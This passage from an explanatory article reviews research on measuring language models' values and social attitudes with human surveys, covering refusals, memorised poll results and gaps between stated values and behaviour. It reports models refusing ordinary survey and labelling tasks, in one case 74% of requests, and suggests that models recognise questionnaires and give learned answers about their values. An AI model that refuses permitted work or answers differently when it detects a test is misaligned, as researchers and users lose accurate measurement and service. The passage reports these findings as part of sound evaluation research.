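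These employees were not weighing values against each other, but Libovický found a similar problem with 143 questions from the World Values Survey. He had four small models answer the whole questionnaire in each conversation, which he treated as one respondent. With written reasoning and random sampling, Mistral 7B's average answers were about as close to those of Americans as the averages of some Western countries are to each other. The correlations between its answers were much less realistic, with a distance of 1.62 from the American pattern, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between countries. Its answers were also more strongly correlated than people's, as if each simulated person followed one rigid outlook.

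### Answers that sound acceptable

Sociologists use factorial surveys to reduce social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of. Respondents rate short descriptions of people or situations that differ in several traits at once, so researchers can estimate the effect of each trait without asking directly about prejudice.

Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave four such surveys to 11 models and to about 500 people per survey. In one, respondents imagined being landlords and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men. Four of the six tuned models rated trans women 0.05 to 0.15 points higher than men, and the other two rated the two groups almost equally. In another survey, Llama and Mistral models were more willing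 to hire Black applicants than white ones, while people showed no significant difference.

Other tests of the same models gave less favourable results. When a short text did not contain the answer to a question about two people, the models tended to choose the stereotyped answer. They also produced more toxic text when continuing sentences about African Americans than about European Americans.

Weeber and colleagues suggest that a word such as "trans" triggers a response the models learned during tuning. They did not examine the training data or the models' internal activity, so this remains a hypothesis. The strength of the contrast between the tests also varies by trait. On the question test, where 0 means no preference, the tuned models scored 17 to 38 for age but only 0.4 to 5.7 for race. Age was not among the traits on which the surveys most clearly showed models favouring a disadvantaged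 group.

Questions about value tradeoffs may have the same weakness if they name the values. A model may have learned to treat the word "privacy" with respect without giving privacy itself much weight. A tester could check this by describing the loss of privacy without using the word, for example by saying that council staff will be able to see who visits the addiction clinic.

### When a model refuses

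Many scores leave out refusals, which can make a model seem to match people when it usually doesn't answer. Suppose residents split 60–40 in favor of cameras, while a model answers yes in 30% of samples, answers no in 20% and refuses in the rest. If the tester drops the refusals and rescales, the model matches the residents exactly. If refusal counts as an answer that no resident gave, the total variation distance (TV) between the model and the residents is ½ (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.5.

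Models refuse more often on some of the questions that matter most for measuring value tradeoffs. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared several ways of measuring the preferences of eight models. When asked directly for an exchange rate between two outcomes, the models gave a valid answer 71.9% of the time and refused 8.6% of the time. They gave valid answers to a qualitative version 92.3% of the time. The study concludes that a refusal rate depends on both the model and the method, so a tester can't assume that it will carry over to another questionnaire.

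Dropping a question changes what the test covers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) left out European Social Survey questions that at least one model always refused. These included the two questions that people skipped most often, one about where they place themselves between left and right and one about whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. The remaining questions were presumably less sensitive. Tjuatja and colleagues left out an entire model, GPT-4, because it gave so few valid answers.

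Refusals also fall unevenly across simulated people. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered a survey about abortion as 627 women. It refused at least once for 8.1% of the white personas and for 75.0% of those whose race was "Other". Removing the refusals would therefore change the mix of personas.

Forcing a model to answer reduces missing data but replaces its ordinary behaviour, which may be to refuse. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models refused more often when the prompt let them. Llama 2 13B refused 74% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive. Letting models reason before answering can also reduce missing data. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), it cut the number of refusals and other unusable responses from 41 to 10 for Llama 8B and from 123 to 69 for Gemma 12B when models gave written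 answers to OpinionQA questions.

### Survey results in the training data

Pollsters publish their results, so a model may match public opinion because the percentages were in its training data. Such a match would show some knowledge of people's disagreements, but it would be little evidence of how the model handles new ones.

It is hard to find out what a model has memorised. *Plausible but Not Valid* asked models to recite the Lithuanian questions, and the best model succeeded only 4.7% of the time. Models that recalled more did not score higher. But this tests only memory of the wording, and a model could know the survey results without it.

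*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) tested whether models remembered the survey's results. When the researchers named the survey and allowed "unknown" as an answer, the models declined to give a figure all 180 times. When the researchers insisted on a best guess, two models complied, and their average errors fell from 7.65 to 7.11 points and from 8.84 to 7.27 points. The models may therefore have vaguely remembered the results, but they weren't reproducing the exact figures. For one question about being a victim of crime, the true figure was 3.9%, while the estimate was 8.4% without the survey's name and 10.1% with it.

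A safer design uses surveys conducted after the model's training. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) used a survey on the 2025 German election because most of the models it tested had older training data. Chen and colleagues used only the 2016–2024 waves of the American survey, and they say this only partly reduces the problem.

Familiar questions seem to be easier. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but were off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. Memory could explain the difference, but so could party membership, which predicts approval of a president unusually well.

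### Stated values and actions

A questionnaire is useful mainly if it predicts what a model will do for its users. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight open models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They used 104 real requests and dilemmas, each with five possible replies. Earlier research had linked the replies to ten values by having 681 people rate how closely each reply matched their own thinking and complete a values questionnaire. Song and colleagues measured how likely each model was to write each reply, then ranked the values by the probability of the replies linked to them.

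Two versions of the questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaires and the model's replies was only about 0.3. When the researchers used persona prompts, telling models to answer as an older or a right-wing person, for example, the questionnaire scores usually moved in the direction of real group differences, but the replies did not. A model may therefore show realistic group differences on a questionnaire but none in the advice it gives.

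The link between replies and values is loose even for people, although their questionnaire scores did help predict which replies they identified with. The probability of a fixed reply also depends on its length and style. Correcting for length did not close the gap, but scoring fixed replies still doesn't show what a model would write freely. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, studied freely written dialogue in 4,941 scenarios and found that it often failed to match the values the models stated, even when the models reasoned explicitly first.

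People also show a gap between the values they state and the choices they make. *Knowing But Not Doing* compared questionnaire scores with choices in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The correlation between stated values and choices averaged 0.32 for ten models and was 0.41 for 47 people. Each correlation covers only ten values, so the difference is weak evidence that the gap is larger in models.

The larger contrast was in how much individuals varied. The ten models' choices gave almost identical value profiles, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' profile also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average person's. Averaging out would produce this pattern, in which every model has the average person's priorities even though many people don't. Some of the variation among people is noise, because each person judged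 only about 107 scenarios, while most models judged thousands.

Models may also recognise that they are taking a test. Song and colleagues found that models could usually identify the value behind a questionnaire item but almost never the value behind a realistic reply. A questionnaire may therefore record the answer a model has learned to give when someone asks about its values.

### The defence of surveys

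Defenders of surveys can accept much of this evidence. Wording also affects people's answers, people also skip awkward questions, and their stated values are a poor guide to their choices. Survey researchers measure these errors and design around them. Shuffling the options, which exposed the models' tendency to choose "A", is a standard technique in human surveys.

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows another set of checks from economists who ask people what they would pay for things that have no market price. Nobody knows the true answers, but economists can test whether people offer more for a larger benefit and whether two methods agree. A tester can apply the same checks to a model's answers about cameras. If the model accepts a certain loss of privacy for a small gain in security, it should also accept that loss for a large gain. A model that fails this check is not weighing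 the two values consistently, whatever its true priorities are.

Surveys can also support a more modest claim. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) defends comparisons with the World Values Survey as descriptions of a model's output under controlled conditions. It treats validity as a case that researchers build from several kinds of evidence. A model's answers can be closer to Swedish answers than to Nigerian ones even if the model has no values in the human sense.

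Researchers can sometimes correct known errors in simulated survey answers. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) examines methods that do this with a small human sample. Suppose a model simulates every resident of the camera city, and 75% say yes. Among 200 residents who also answered a real survey, 74% say yes in the simulation and 61% said yes in the survey. Subtracting the 13-point error from 75% gives a better estimate for the city, 62%, but doesn't improve the model's own answers.

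A flawed questionnaire can still rank models correctly if it affects them all equally. If every model's answers are 10 points too favourable to cameras, the model that gives privacy the most weight will still show the least support for them. But the errors often differ between models. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the answer options, most of the differences between models disappeared, so a ranking based on the original order would have mostly reflected the models' preferences for particular answer letters. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, presenting the profiles as a paragraph instead of a list, with two details left out, changed the order of the models so much that the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.51. Testers comparing models therefore have to measure each model's errors separately and report only differences larger than those errors.
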